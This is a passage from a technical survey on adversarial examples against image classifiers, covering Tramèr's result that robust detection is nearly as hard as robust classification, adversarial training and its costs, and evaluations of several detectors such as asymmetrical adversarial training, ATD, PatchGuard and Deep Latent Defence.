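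Similarity between detectors explains part of this. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, perturbations made against the CLIP detector also defeated the two other detectors that use CLIP, but the network originally trained on ProGAN kept an AUROC of 0.93. Attacking several different detectors at once removes most of this protection, as the last column of the table shows.

The RAID dataset contains 216,000 perturbed images, made by attacking 24,000 originals with three methods at three perturbation budgets. Five recent detectors that weren't used to build it varied in how well they handled the PGD images. At a budget of 16/255, OmniAID's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and DDA's from 0.93 to 0.34, but the other three detectors lost only 20–25% of their AUROC. Eddoubi and colleagues warn that a good result on RAID doesn't prove a detector robust, because an attack designed for that detector may still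 defeat it.

A defender might also blur incoming images to try to remove the perturbation. In Awad and colleagues' tests, blurring after a white-box attack raised the average detection rate back to between 25% and 59%, depending on the attack, compared with 86% for blurred, unattacked fakes. But these attackers did not know about the blurring. Blurring is differentiable, so an adaptive attacker could include it in the objective.

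### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a system that may reject suspicious inputs has only a limited advantage over one that must label them all correctly. If a classifier with a detector is robust at distance ε, it can be turned into a classifier without one that is robust at ε/2, although the new classifier would be too slow to use.

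The theorem covers the detector and the classifier as one system. The system is robust on a clean input $x$ with label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts $x$ and labels it $y$.
- It either rejects or labels as $y$ every input within distance ε of $x$.

The system's robust risk with detection is the share of inputs on which it fails. This measure is stricter than the system defeat rate because it also includes mistakes and false alarms on clean inputs.

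The new classifier first runs the system on its input. If the system accepts the input, the classifier returns the system's label. If the system rejects it, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that input. If there is none, it guesses.

Now take a clean input $x$ on which the system is robust, and let an attacker move it to $\hat{x}$, at most ε/2 away.

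1. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, it labels it $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is sure to find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 and the system accepts it.
3. The search may find some other input $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the system must label $x'$ as $y$ too.

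The classifier is therefore correct for every $\hat{x}$ within ε/2, and its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the system's at ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust at ε. The system labels its input, searches all points within ε/2 for one with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. It accepts a clean $x$ on which the classifier is robust, because every point within ε/2 of $x$ has the same label. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to ε to an $\hat{x}$ that gets a wrong label. The midpoint is within ε/2 of both $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so the search from $\hat{x}$ finds a different label and the system rejects $\hat{x}$.

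Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but this proof works only if the halfway point exists. That point exists for the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms when pixel values can vary continuously, but it may not when distance is the number of changed pixels. For example, two images that differ in three pixels have no image within 1.5 pixels of both. Unlike the main theorem's construction, the converse's new system may also reject any clean input on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean inputs can fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

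### Testing published claims

The theorem lets us compare detectors with classifiers, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best classifier known at the time reached about 79% without extra training data.

Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he bounded the robust risk by adding the false alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. This can count some failures twice, so the real claims may have been even stronger. For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was more robust than the best one known. Here are five of the detectors on CIFAR-10:

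| Detector | Budget for detection | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 1.7 ($L_2$) | at least 90% | 66% |
| ADA | 2.9 ($L_2$) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Joint tests on hidden layers | 4.0 ($L_2$) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Change in logits under noise | 8/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 66% | 79% |

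Wang and colleagues used two detectors without a GAN for comparison, ADA and Mahalanobis distance. The last detector in the table is the only one whose claimed results existing classifiers could match.

If the claims in these papers were right, they implied an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr thinks the claims are more likely to be wrong, mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Stronger attacks have since broken several of the detectors.

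Certified defences provide a useful check because their robustness is mathematically guaranteed. One certified classifier has robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector has 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Certified detection therefore seems to achieve similar robust accuracy at about twice the budget of certified classification, as the theorem would suggest.

A detector can pass this comparison and still be weak. Against FGSM with ε = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' discriminator must have caught at least 91% of attacks at a 20% false alarm rate, and their classifier had a 7.2% error rate. Tramèr's formula gives at least 64% robust accuracy with detection. Half the budget is about 6.4/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The best classifiers in Tramèr's survey had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so 64% is not suspicious, but it rests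 on a single one-step attack that ignored the detector.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem does not prove that robust detection is impossible or provide an attack on any particular detector. People easily recognise slightly perturbed photographs, so robust classifiers presumably exist, and robust detectors may exist too.

It also leaves open whether unlimited computation would make robust classification easier. If it would, then it would be unsurprising that a good detector could imply an excellent but impractically slow classifier. Tramèr argues, reasonably but without proof, that robust classification is more likely to be limited by data than by computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty lies in generalising to new ones, and his construction uses no more training data than the original detector.

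The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches or wholly generated images. A patch is usually measured by the area it covers, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so step 3 of the proof fails. A wholly generated image has no clean original nearby whose label the system should recover. For generated images, the evidence against detectors comes from experiments such as RAID.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

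A low defeat rate may mean that the detector is strong or that the attack was poor. Several signs point to a poor attack:

- **The attack ignores the detector.** Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, in *GAT*, describe detection methods as valid only when the attacker is oblivious to them, and they trained their own detectors adversarially for that reason.
- **One part of the loss drowns out the other.** When $D(x)$ is one in a million, its gradient is about a million times smaller than the gradient of its logit. If a joint loss uses $D(x)$ directly, the classifier's term can swamp it, and the attack then behaves almost as if there were no detector. Using logits avoids this.
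- **The loss wastes the budget.** An attack can keep raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label long after the label has changed, which leaves less of the perturbation for the detector. Carlini and Wagner cap that term for this reason. A term with the wrong sign is worse still.
- **The gradients are masked.** A masked gradient is zero or misleading even though harmful inputs exist nearby. If a detector rounds pixel values before scoring them, for example, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has nothing to follow. One symptom is a white-box attack that does worse than an attack transferred from another model, because the white-box attacker could have used the transferred attack as well.
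- **The attack fails even without a budget.** It should then succeed every time, since the attacker could substitute a real image of another class. If it doesn't, the search is at fault.
- **The detector survives an absurd budget.** The detector that runs joint tests on hidden layers reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST, at a false alarm rate of up to 20% and an $L_2$ budget of 8.9. Tramèr points out that this budget is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. A competent attack would have reduced the detector to chance.
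- **The only dataset is MNIST.** Several of the 2017 detectors made attacks on MNIST slightly harder but gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10, so a good result on handwritten digits may not carry over to photographs.

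## Adversarial training of the classifier and of the discriminator

Most detectors fail against a white-box attacker because their training includes nothing like the attacker's search for inputs that fool them. Adversarial training runs that search during training and teaches the model to resist the inputs it finds. It can make both the base classifier and the discriminator harder to fool, but it has considerable drawbacks, and even the best resulting models remain vulnerable to many attacks.

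### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on clean inputs. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst input that an attacker could make from each clean one. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is the training. One training step goes as follows:

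1. Take a batch of clean images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the parameters θ fixed and run PGD on each image, usually from a random starting point inside the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, still using the correct labels.
4. Treat the perturbations as constants and change θ to lower that loss.
5. Discard the perturbed images. They were bad cases for the old θ, so the next step has to make new ones.

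Step 4 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on θ. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at that perturbation is still the gradient of the maximum loss if the attack has found the true maximum and only one perturbation reaches it. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the result depends on how good the training attack is.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a case where the training attack was probably too weak. The ME-Net defence randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its adversarially trained version reached 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack much like the one used in training. A new attack that averaged its gradient over 40 random deletions cut this to 32%. The same architecture reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust.

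### Robust accuracy of the classifier

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, measured under AutoAttack at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The same model labels 93.6% of clean images correctly. Out of 1,000 test images, it therefore mislabels 64 without any attack and another 183 under AutoAttack.

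*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set this record by taking an adversarially trained model and adding operations that suppress small variations in its features, which raised its robust accuracy from 73.71%. Bunzel's comparison has no CIFAR-10 model newer than 2024, so a better one may exist outside the leaderboard. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the comparison average only 53.4% robust accuracy at this budget.

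By Tramèr's reduction, a detector with robust accuracy above 75% at 16/255 would imply the existence of a classifier more robust than the record holder.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers rarely state how accurate the same network would be without adversarial training. Bunzel matched nearly every robust model with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture, and also compared it with the most accurate standard model of any kind:

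| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to similar standard model | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

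The gap between an adversarially trained model and a similar standard model is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces performance, although about half of the matches are approximate. The gap to the best standard model matters more to a defender who can choose any classifier.

That second gap is 5.9 points for the record-holding CIFAR-10 model, since the best standard model is 99.5% accurate. Suppose that one input in a thousand is attacked and every attack on the standard model succeeds. Among 100,000 inputs, the robust model makes about 5,900 more errors on clean images and prevents about 75 successful attacks. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacked. At one in a thousand, a successful attack would have to be about 78 times as bad as an ordinary mistake for the two models to be equally good.

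### The cost in computation

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so an update with ten steps takes eleven forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Testing also takes many passes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) notes that a single adversarial example takes dozens, and it evaluates robustness on only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images to save computation.

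Faster methods typically replace the many small steps with a single large one. Their main risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks while still withstanding the weaker one it trains on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed, and a small network, ResNet-18, reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The only better result in the paper's comparison came from a multi-step method that requires several times as much computation.

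### Perturbations outside the training budget

Adversarial training covers the perturbations inside one budget, measured in one norm. How quickly protection fades outside it varies. Yin and colleagues tested the classifiers of Mądry and colleagues at budgets slightly above those used in training:

| Dataset | Training budget | Error at that budget | Larger budget | Error at larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
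| MNIST | 0.3 | 8% | 0.4 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53% | 12/255 | 71% |

The MNIST classifier collapsed just outside its budget, while the CIFAR-10 classifier got worse more gradually.

Changing the norm can be just as damaging. An $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 rules out a large change to any pixel, so training with it includes no attacks that change a few pixels completely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) runs such attacks on classifiers trained for $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ robustness, changing up to 20 pixels per CIFAR-10 image. The attacks fooled one $L_2$-trained classifier on most of the test images. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in several norms and likewise found failures that the usual $L_\infty$ test had missed.

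A defender who relies on an adversarially trained classifier therefore has to guess what kind of perturbation an attacker will use.

### Rob-GAN and GanDef

Two schemes from 2019 combined adversarial training with a GAN. In Rob-GAN, by Liu and Hsieh, the discriminator trains on generated images and on real images perturbed by PGD. It also predicts the class, so it serves as a robust classifier too. In GanDef, the discriminator receives the classifier's output instead of the image and predicts whether the input was perturbed. The classifier learns to produce outputs that don't reveal this.

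Rob-GAN and GanDef both use the discriminator to improve a classifier, and neither produces a detector of perturbed inputs. Rob-GAN's discriminator learns to classify perturbed photographs as real, and GanDef works best when its discriminator can no longer distinguish clean inputs from perturbed ones.

### One detector per class

Yin and colleagues adversarially train the detector itself, a method they call asymmetrical adversarial training. They train a separate detector for each class. When the base classifier labels an image "dog", the dog detector decides whether to accept it.

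If an attack has succeeded, the image that reaches the dog detector is really of some other class. The dog detector therefore trains on clean dogs and on perturbed images of everything else. It never trains on perturbed dogs, hence "asymmetrical". Let $D_k(x)$ be the probability, according to detector $k$, that $x$ is a genuine member of class $k$. The objective is

$$\min_{D_k} \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\left[-\log D_k(x)\right]}_{\text{clean, own class}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} -\log\left(1 - D_k(x+\delta)\right)\right]}_{\text{worst case, other classes}}$$

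Strictly, the maximum should cover only perturbations that also make the base classifier output $k$, since no others reach this detector. Yin and colleagues drop that condition, which makes the problem easier to solve. The maximum then covers a larger set, so the detector trains on an upper bound of the worst-case loss over the perturbations that can reach it.

This is the GAN objective with the signs reversed and $x+\delta$ in place of $G(z)$. PGD replaces the generator and starts from real images of other classes instead of random noise.

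Because this training resembles GAN training, perfect training raises the same problem. Without a perturbation budget, the attack could make every cat and truck image match the real dogs, and the ideal score would be 1/2 for all of them. The budget prevents this by keeping perturbed images close to the originals. Suppose, in one dimension, that class $k$ sits at 0 and everything else at 1. With a budget of 0.3, the attack can move the other images only as far as 0.7, so the detector can still give a high score at 0 and a low one at 0.7. With a budget of 1, the attack can move them all to 0, and no detector could separate them from class $k$.

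A larger budget forces the detector to learn more about what the class looks like but also makes training harder. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained at 2/255 became robust within a few thousand iterations, and its AUROC on unperturbed images stayed at about 0.998. A detector trained at 8/255 had not converged after 20,000 iterations, and its AUROC on unperturbed images fell from 0.997 to 0.991.

The step size of the attack used in training also affects detection. A detector trained at 2/255 with steps of 1/255 had an AUROC of 0.997 against ten steps of 0.5/255 but only 0.885 against 40 steps of 0.1/255. Training with steps of 0.5/255 gave 0.987 and 0.989 against the same two attacks. The first detector had apparently learned to recognise the crude noise that large steps leave.

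The AUROCs of the ten CIFAR-10 detectors under PGD at 8/255 ranged from 0.79 for cats to 0.96 for cars and averaged 0.89. Running PGD for 500 steps instead of 40 lowered the airplane detector's AUROC only from 0.923 to 0.920. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Yin and colleagues picked the best CIFAR-10 results on the test set.

With ten detectors, the method also takes about ten times the memory of a single classifier with the same architecture and classifies images about ten times as slowly. In a timing test, computing the attacks for one training step took 1.85 seconds, compared with 0.68 seconds for an ordinary adversarially trained classifier.

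The detectors can work with or without a base classifier. Without one, the system gives the image the label of the highest-scoring detector, or rejects the image if that score is below the threshold.

Yin and colleagues count natural images as positives, so their "false positive rate" is the system defeat rate. The re-evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues uses the same term for the false alarm rate, so a "false positive rate" of 5% there means that 5% of natural images are wrongly flagged.

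### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the designers of this defence "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected it to survive. The design was simple, and Yin and colleagues had tested it with an attack on the whole system. But that attack had a flaw in its loss. Here are the robust accuracies of the released CIFAR-10 detectors at 8/255, with a false alarm rate of 5%:

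| System | Original attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|
| Base classifier with detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors alone | 55% | 37% |

The original attack on the version with a base classifier first made the classifier give a wrong label, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the attack has changed a cat's label to "dog" but the truck detector has the highest score, it uses its budget to raise the truck detector's score, although the system will use only the dog detector.

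The attack against the detectors alone raised the highest wrong-class score without checking whether it exceeded the correct class's score. Raising every score equally improves this loss but leaves the predicted label correct, so the attack could fail even with an unlimited budget.

The improved attack targets each of the nine wrong classes separately, runs 100 PGD steps on each, and keeps the best result. When there is a base classifier, the attack first makes it choose the target class by a small margin, then raises only that class's detector score. When there are only detectors, it first makes the target class's detector score the highest, then raises it further.

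The base classifier seems to have made the system weaker. It is an ordinary network that small perturbations easily fool, so the attacker's only real obstacle is one detector's threshold. Without the base classifier, the attacker would also have to make that detector's score higher than the score from the detector for the correct class.

Even so, 37% is a poor result. In Yin and colleagues' tests, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier labelled about 47% of attacked images correctly at the same budget, without rejecting any. Yin and colleagues also reported that defeating their CIFAR-10 detectors took an average $L_2$ perturbation of 1.5, up from 1.1 for the best earlier method. They measured this with the same flawed loss, so the true distance is probably smaller.

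Some robustness survived because the detectors had trained on strong attacks against themselves. Tramèr and colleagues give several reasons to think the remaining robustness is real. The detectors are ordinary networks with no sign of masked gradients, and an unlimited attack on one of them produces a recognisable picture of its class, as it does with other robust models. Doubling the number of PGD steps and adding ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

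They also suggest training every detector on every perturbed image. Each detector currently learns to give low scores to perturbed images of other classes, but not to keep its score high on perturbed images of its own class. An attacker can therefore lower the correct detector's score as well as raise a wrong one's. The added training might prevent this.

### An adversarially trained GAN discriminator

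Kong and Ramanan left tests of OpenGAN on perturbed inputs to future work. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, ran such a test and proposed an adversarially trained version, which they call ATD. CIFAR-10 supplied the familiar images and eight other datasets the outliers. The attacks were white-box PGD at 8/255, with 10 steps against existing detectors and 100 against ATD. The table gives AUROCs:

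| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN, pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The OpenGAN rows are direct evidence that a discriminator retained from ordinary GAN training fails against a white-box attacker. After ten steps of PGD, the pixel version scored almost every attacked outlier above almost every familiar image. The feature version did better but was still worse than guessing.

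ATD keeps OpenGAN's three sources of data and attacks two of them during training:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[\log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta))\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\log\left(1 - \max_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta))\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is a frozen feature extractor taken from an adversarially trained classifier, and α, set to 0.5, is the weight on the real outliers. Within the budget, the attack lowers the scores of familiar images and raises those of outliers. The generator produces features instead of images, which is an easier task. ATD doesn't attack the generated features, since the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. In a version that worked on pixels, attacking the generated images slightly lowered AUROC.

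Like OpenGAN, the method needs real outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used photographs of food for training and house numbers to choose the checkpoint.

Their ablations separate the effect of the discriminator's training from that of the features:

| Features | Discriminator's training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary classifier | Adversarial | 0.706 | 0.029 |
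| From a robust classifier | Ordinary | 0.947 | 0.511 |
| None (pixels) | Adversarial | 0.923 | 0.560 |
| From a robust classifier | Adversarial | 0.943 | 0.693 |

Adversarial training of the discriminator did not help on top of ordinary features, probably because a small change to the image can change those features almost arbitrarily. Robust features with an ordinary discriminator gave much of the benefit. A defender who wants to run a discriminator on features should therefore make the feature extractor robust first.

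An AUROC of 0.862 against attacked outliers is a large improvement on OpenGAN, but too low for a dependable defence. If inlier and outlier scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch only about 46% of the attacked outliers. The evaluation used PGD from a single random start, so it could have been stronger. Attacks transferred from seven other detectors did less damage than the white-box attack, so there is no obvious sign of masked gradients.

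ATD also detects only part of what a retained discriminator is meant to detect. Its first term trains the discriminator to accept perturbed images of familiar classes, so ATD should accept an image of a cat perturbed until the classifier labels it "dog". ATD detects unfamiliar content that an attacker has tried to disguise. This is closer to the problem of detecting generated inputs, but the outliers in these tests came from existing image collections, not generators.

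### Anomaly detectors without real anomalies

A defender who has no anomalies can't train a detector on attacked ones. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes synthetic anomalies from normal images. It finds a region that probably belongs to the main object, distorts it inside a small rotated rectangle, and records the rectangle's position. A vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a grid of patches, then learns to give each patch an anomaly score. Training applies ten steps of PGD at 8/255 to both the normal images and the synthetic anomalies.

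Across eight industrial and medical datasets, PatchGuard's average AUROC for detecting anomalous images was 0.893 without an attack and 0.741 under 1,000 steps of PGD. The best detector on clean images, GLASS, fell from 0.981 to 0.074. Nafez and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, two other automated attacks (CAA and A³), and two attacks designed for image segmentation (SegPGD and SEA). On MVTec-AD, a standard set of photographs of manufactured objects, PatchGuard's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.75 under all of them. Consistent results across different attacks are better evidence than the single PGD test of ATD, although the defence's own designers ran all of these tests.

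Adversarial training explains only part of PatchGuard's robustness. When Nafez and colleagues adversarially trained GLASS, which makes its own synthetic anomalies, its AUROC under attack on MVTec-AD rose only to 0.267, compared with 0.711 for PatchGuard. PatchGuard still reached 0.620 when trained on GLASS's synthetic anomalies, so its network and loss account for most of the difference. One part of the loss encourages each patch to draw on information from many others, and removing it lowered PatchGuard's AUROC under attack to 0.607.

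Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, work with even less data. Their main tests use four normal images of each kind of object. A frozen network, DINOv2, turns each image into patch features, and a patch counts as anomalous if its features are far from every patch in the four images. The defence has two parts:

- A small network, the purifier, learns to map the features of noisy or attacked images back to the features of the clean originals.
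- The system scores eight slightly shifted copies of the test image and takes the median for each patch, because a shift disrupts a perturbation designed for a particular grid of patches.

The purifier trains on examples perturbed by attacks on the frozen network, rather than on the purifier as it learns, so this is not quite adversarial training as defined here.

Nearest-neighbour distances give an attacker poor gradients, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a substitute network to predict the distances and ran 20 steps of PGD through it. They also built an adaptive attack that includes the purifier and averages its gradient over random shifts. All attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROCs for detecting anomalous images, including their own rerun of PatchGuard, which trains on the full datasets:

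| Dataset | PatchGuard, PGD | Few-shot, no defence, PGD | Few-shot, defended, PGD | Few-shot, defended, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 0.683 | 0.258 | 0.762 | 0.671 |
| VisA | 0.758 | 0.249 | 0.618 | 0.625 |
| MPDD | 0.706 | 0.321 | 0.594 | 0.554 |

The few-shot method beats PatchGuard on MVTec-AD under PGD, but not under the adaptive attack. On VisA, the adaptive attack was slightly less effective than plain PGD. An attacker who knows the whole defence can always use plain PGD, so a stronger adaptive attack probably exists. Still, the defence is attractive when data are scarce, because it needs four images and no retraining of the large network. It lowered clean AUROC by at most about 2.4 points in these tests.

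### A verifier trained on joint attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far built their verifier, the second classifier mentioned earlier, for perturbed inputs. It starts as a copy of the base classifier and is then adversarially trained while the base classifier stays fixed. The system rejects an image when the verifier gives too low a probability to the base classifier's label. The class term in Wang and colleagues' detector applies the same check using a GAN discriminator.

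Each training step runs seven PGD iterations at 8/255 to find an image that the base classifier gives a chosen wrong label and the verifier no longer labels correctly. The attack also makes the classifier's internal activations resemble those of the chosen class, a pattern the paper calls a signature. The verifier then learns to give this image its original label while keeping its predictions on clean images close to the base classifier's.

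The verifier faced four attacks that targeted it and the classifier together. Only PGD had been part of its training. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the third attack refines AutoAttack's results with PGD aimed at the detector. These are the averages on CIFAR-10 over three training runs:

| Attack | Budget | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Accepted at the chosen threshold |
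|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 ($L_\infty$) | 0.791 | 21.5% | 57.2% |
| APGD | 8/255 ($L_\infty$) | 0.791 | 21.5% | 57.5% |
| AutoAttack, refined | 8/255 ($L_\infty$) | 0.792 | 21.5% | 57.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 3.0 ($L_2$) | 0.645 | 1.4% | 95.6% |

The last column counts attacked images that had fooled the base classifier, using a threshold that rejected 5.6% of clean images. Under PGD, four detectors without adversarial training, each attacked through its own score, accepted 98% to 100% of these images.

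Adversarial training accounts for almost all of the improvement. In an ablation, removing it lowered the verifier's AUROC under PGD from 0.82 to 0.01. The signatures, which give the method its name, made detection worse. Removing them raised AUROC under PGD from 0.791 to 0.832 and lowered the share of attacks accepted from 57% to 51%. They did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

The verifier resists $L_2$ attacks much better on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, where it accepted only 38% of the attacks. Image size may explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, an $L_2$ budget of 3.0 allows larger changes than the budget used in training. STL-10 images have nine times as many values at full size, so the same budget, spread evenly, allows a change of only about 4.6/255 in each value, well inside the training range. The failure on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due as much to the size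 of the budget as to the change of norm.

A defender could instead adversarially train the classifier and use no detector. The attacks on the verifier's base classifier almost always succeeded, so at 8/255 they defeated the whole system on more than half of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly. A network of the same type, trained with the fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, misclassified just under half of all test images under AutoAttack. The attacks on the verifier also had to produce a wrong class chosen in advance, and an attacker who could choose the easiest class might succeed more often.

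The verifier's main advantage is on clean images. The base classifier keeps its accuracy of about 93%, whereas the adversarially trained verifier is only 86% accurate on its own. The drawback is that the system rejects about one clean image in eighteen, but a user can see a rejection and respond to it, unlike a wrong label.

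## Whether two layers resist more than one

Results for each layer by itself can't show how much a detector adds to an adversarially trained classifier. A proper test needs four systems, each attacked in two ways:

| System | Grey-box attack is aimed at | White-box attack is aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Ordinary classifier | The same |
| Detector only | Ordinary classifier | Ordinary classifier and detector |
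| Adversarial training only | Adversarially trained classifier | The same |
| Both | Adversarially trained classifier | Adversarially trained classifier and detector |

A grey-box attacker knows the whole classifier, so the two columns differ only for systems that have a detector. That leaves six system defeat rates to measure, all with the same perturbation budget and both detectors set to the same false alarm rate.

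The main comparison is between the two layers together and adversarial training alone, under white-box attack. The detector also has to beat random rejection, because rejecting 5% of inputs at random would cut the defeat rate from, for example, 40% to 38%.

None of the combined systems described below has results for all six, and none uses a retained discriminator as its detector.

### Why the two rates don't multiply

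Suppose that 10% of grey-box attacks pass the detector, and that the best attack within the budget fools the adversarially trained classifier on 40% of images. Multiplying the two rates gives a 4% rate of defeating both layers. Even for a grey-box attack, this assumes that inputs that fool the classifier are as likely as others to pass the detector. Otherwise, the rate on a fixed set of attacked images could be anything from 0% to 10%.

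A white-box attacker can defeat both layers more often than a grey-box attacker because it can keep searching for a perturbation that passes the detector. Out of 1,000 images, 400 have at least one perturbation that fools the classifier. A grey-box attack finds one such perturbation for each, and about 40 of them pass the detector. If a white-box attacker gets ten tries per image, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, it succeeds on 65% of the 400 images, which is a defeat rate of 26% across all 1,000. With 50 tries, the rate is almost 40%. Real tries would not be independent, but the attacker could also use the detector's gradient to guide its search.

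The only guarantee is that adding a detector that only rejects inputs won't raise the defeat rate above the classifier's own 40%, because any input that defeats the system must fool the classifier. This guarantee holds only if the 40% comes from the strongest possible attack.

The detector alone provides no such guarantee. An attacker who only had to get past it could submit the photograph unchanged, since about 95% of clean photographs pass. Its resistance to a white-box attack can therefore only be measured together with a classifier.

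### The cost on clean inputs

With a 5% false alarm rate and a classifier that is 87% accurate on clean images, the system accepts and correctly labels about 83% of clean images (0.95 × 0.87) if the two kinds of error are independent. The figure could be as high as 87% if every false alarm falls on an image the classifier would have mislabelled, or as low as 82% if none does.

The two layers' errors are probably not independent, because the detector is likely to reject some of the same odd or blurred photographs that the classifier would mislabel. Those false alarms prevent wrong labels, so the detector does less harm than its false alarm rate suggests, at least where a rejection is less harmful than a wrong label.

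### Deep Latent Defence

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) built a detector around an adversarially trained classifier in *Deep Latent Defence*. They expected the layers to help each other because adversarial training makes a network's features more robust, which gives the detector better information. The ablations of ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator described earlier, support this idea.

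Small networks called encoders take the output of the classifier's early layers and compress it to 10 numbers for MNIST or 100 for SVHN. Their training is also adversarial and places images of the same class close together. For each new image, the detector finds the ten nearest training images in each encoder's space and counts how many are not in the class the classifier chose. If the total is too high, it rejects the image.

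The paper reports the share of attacked images that the system either labels correctly or detects. Subtracting that from 100% gives the system defeat rate:

| Dataset and attack | Classifier fooled | System defeated | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 8.8% | 2.4% | 72% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 88.3% | 3.9% | 96% |
| MNIST, adaptive | 7.4% | 4.4% | 40% |
| SVHN, PGD | 77.4% | 20.3% | 74% |
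| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 96.8% | 0.6% | 99% |
| SVHN, adaptive | 71.1% | 48.7% | 32% |

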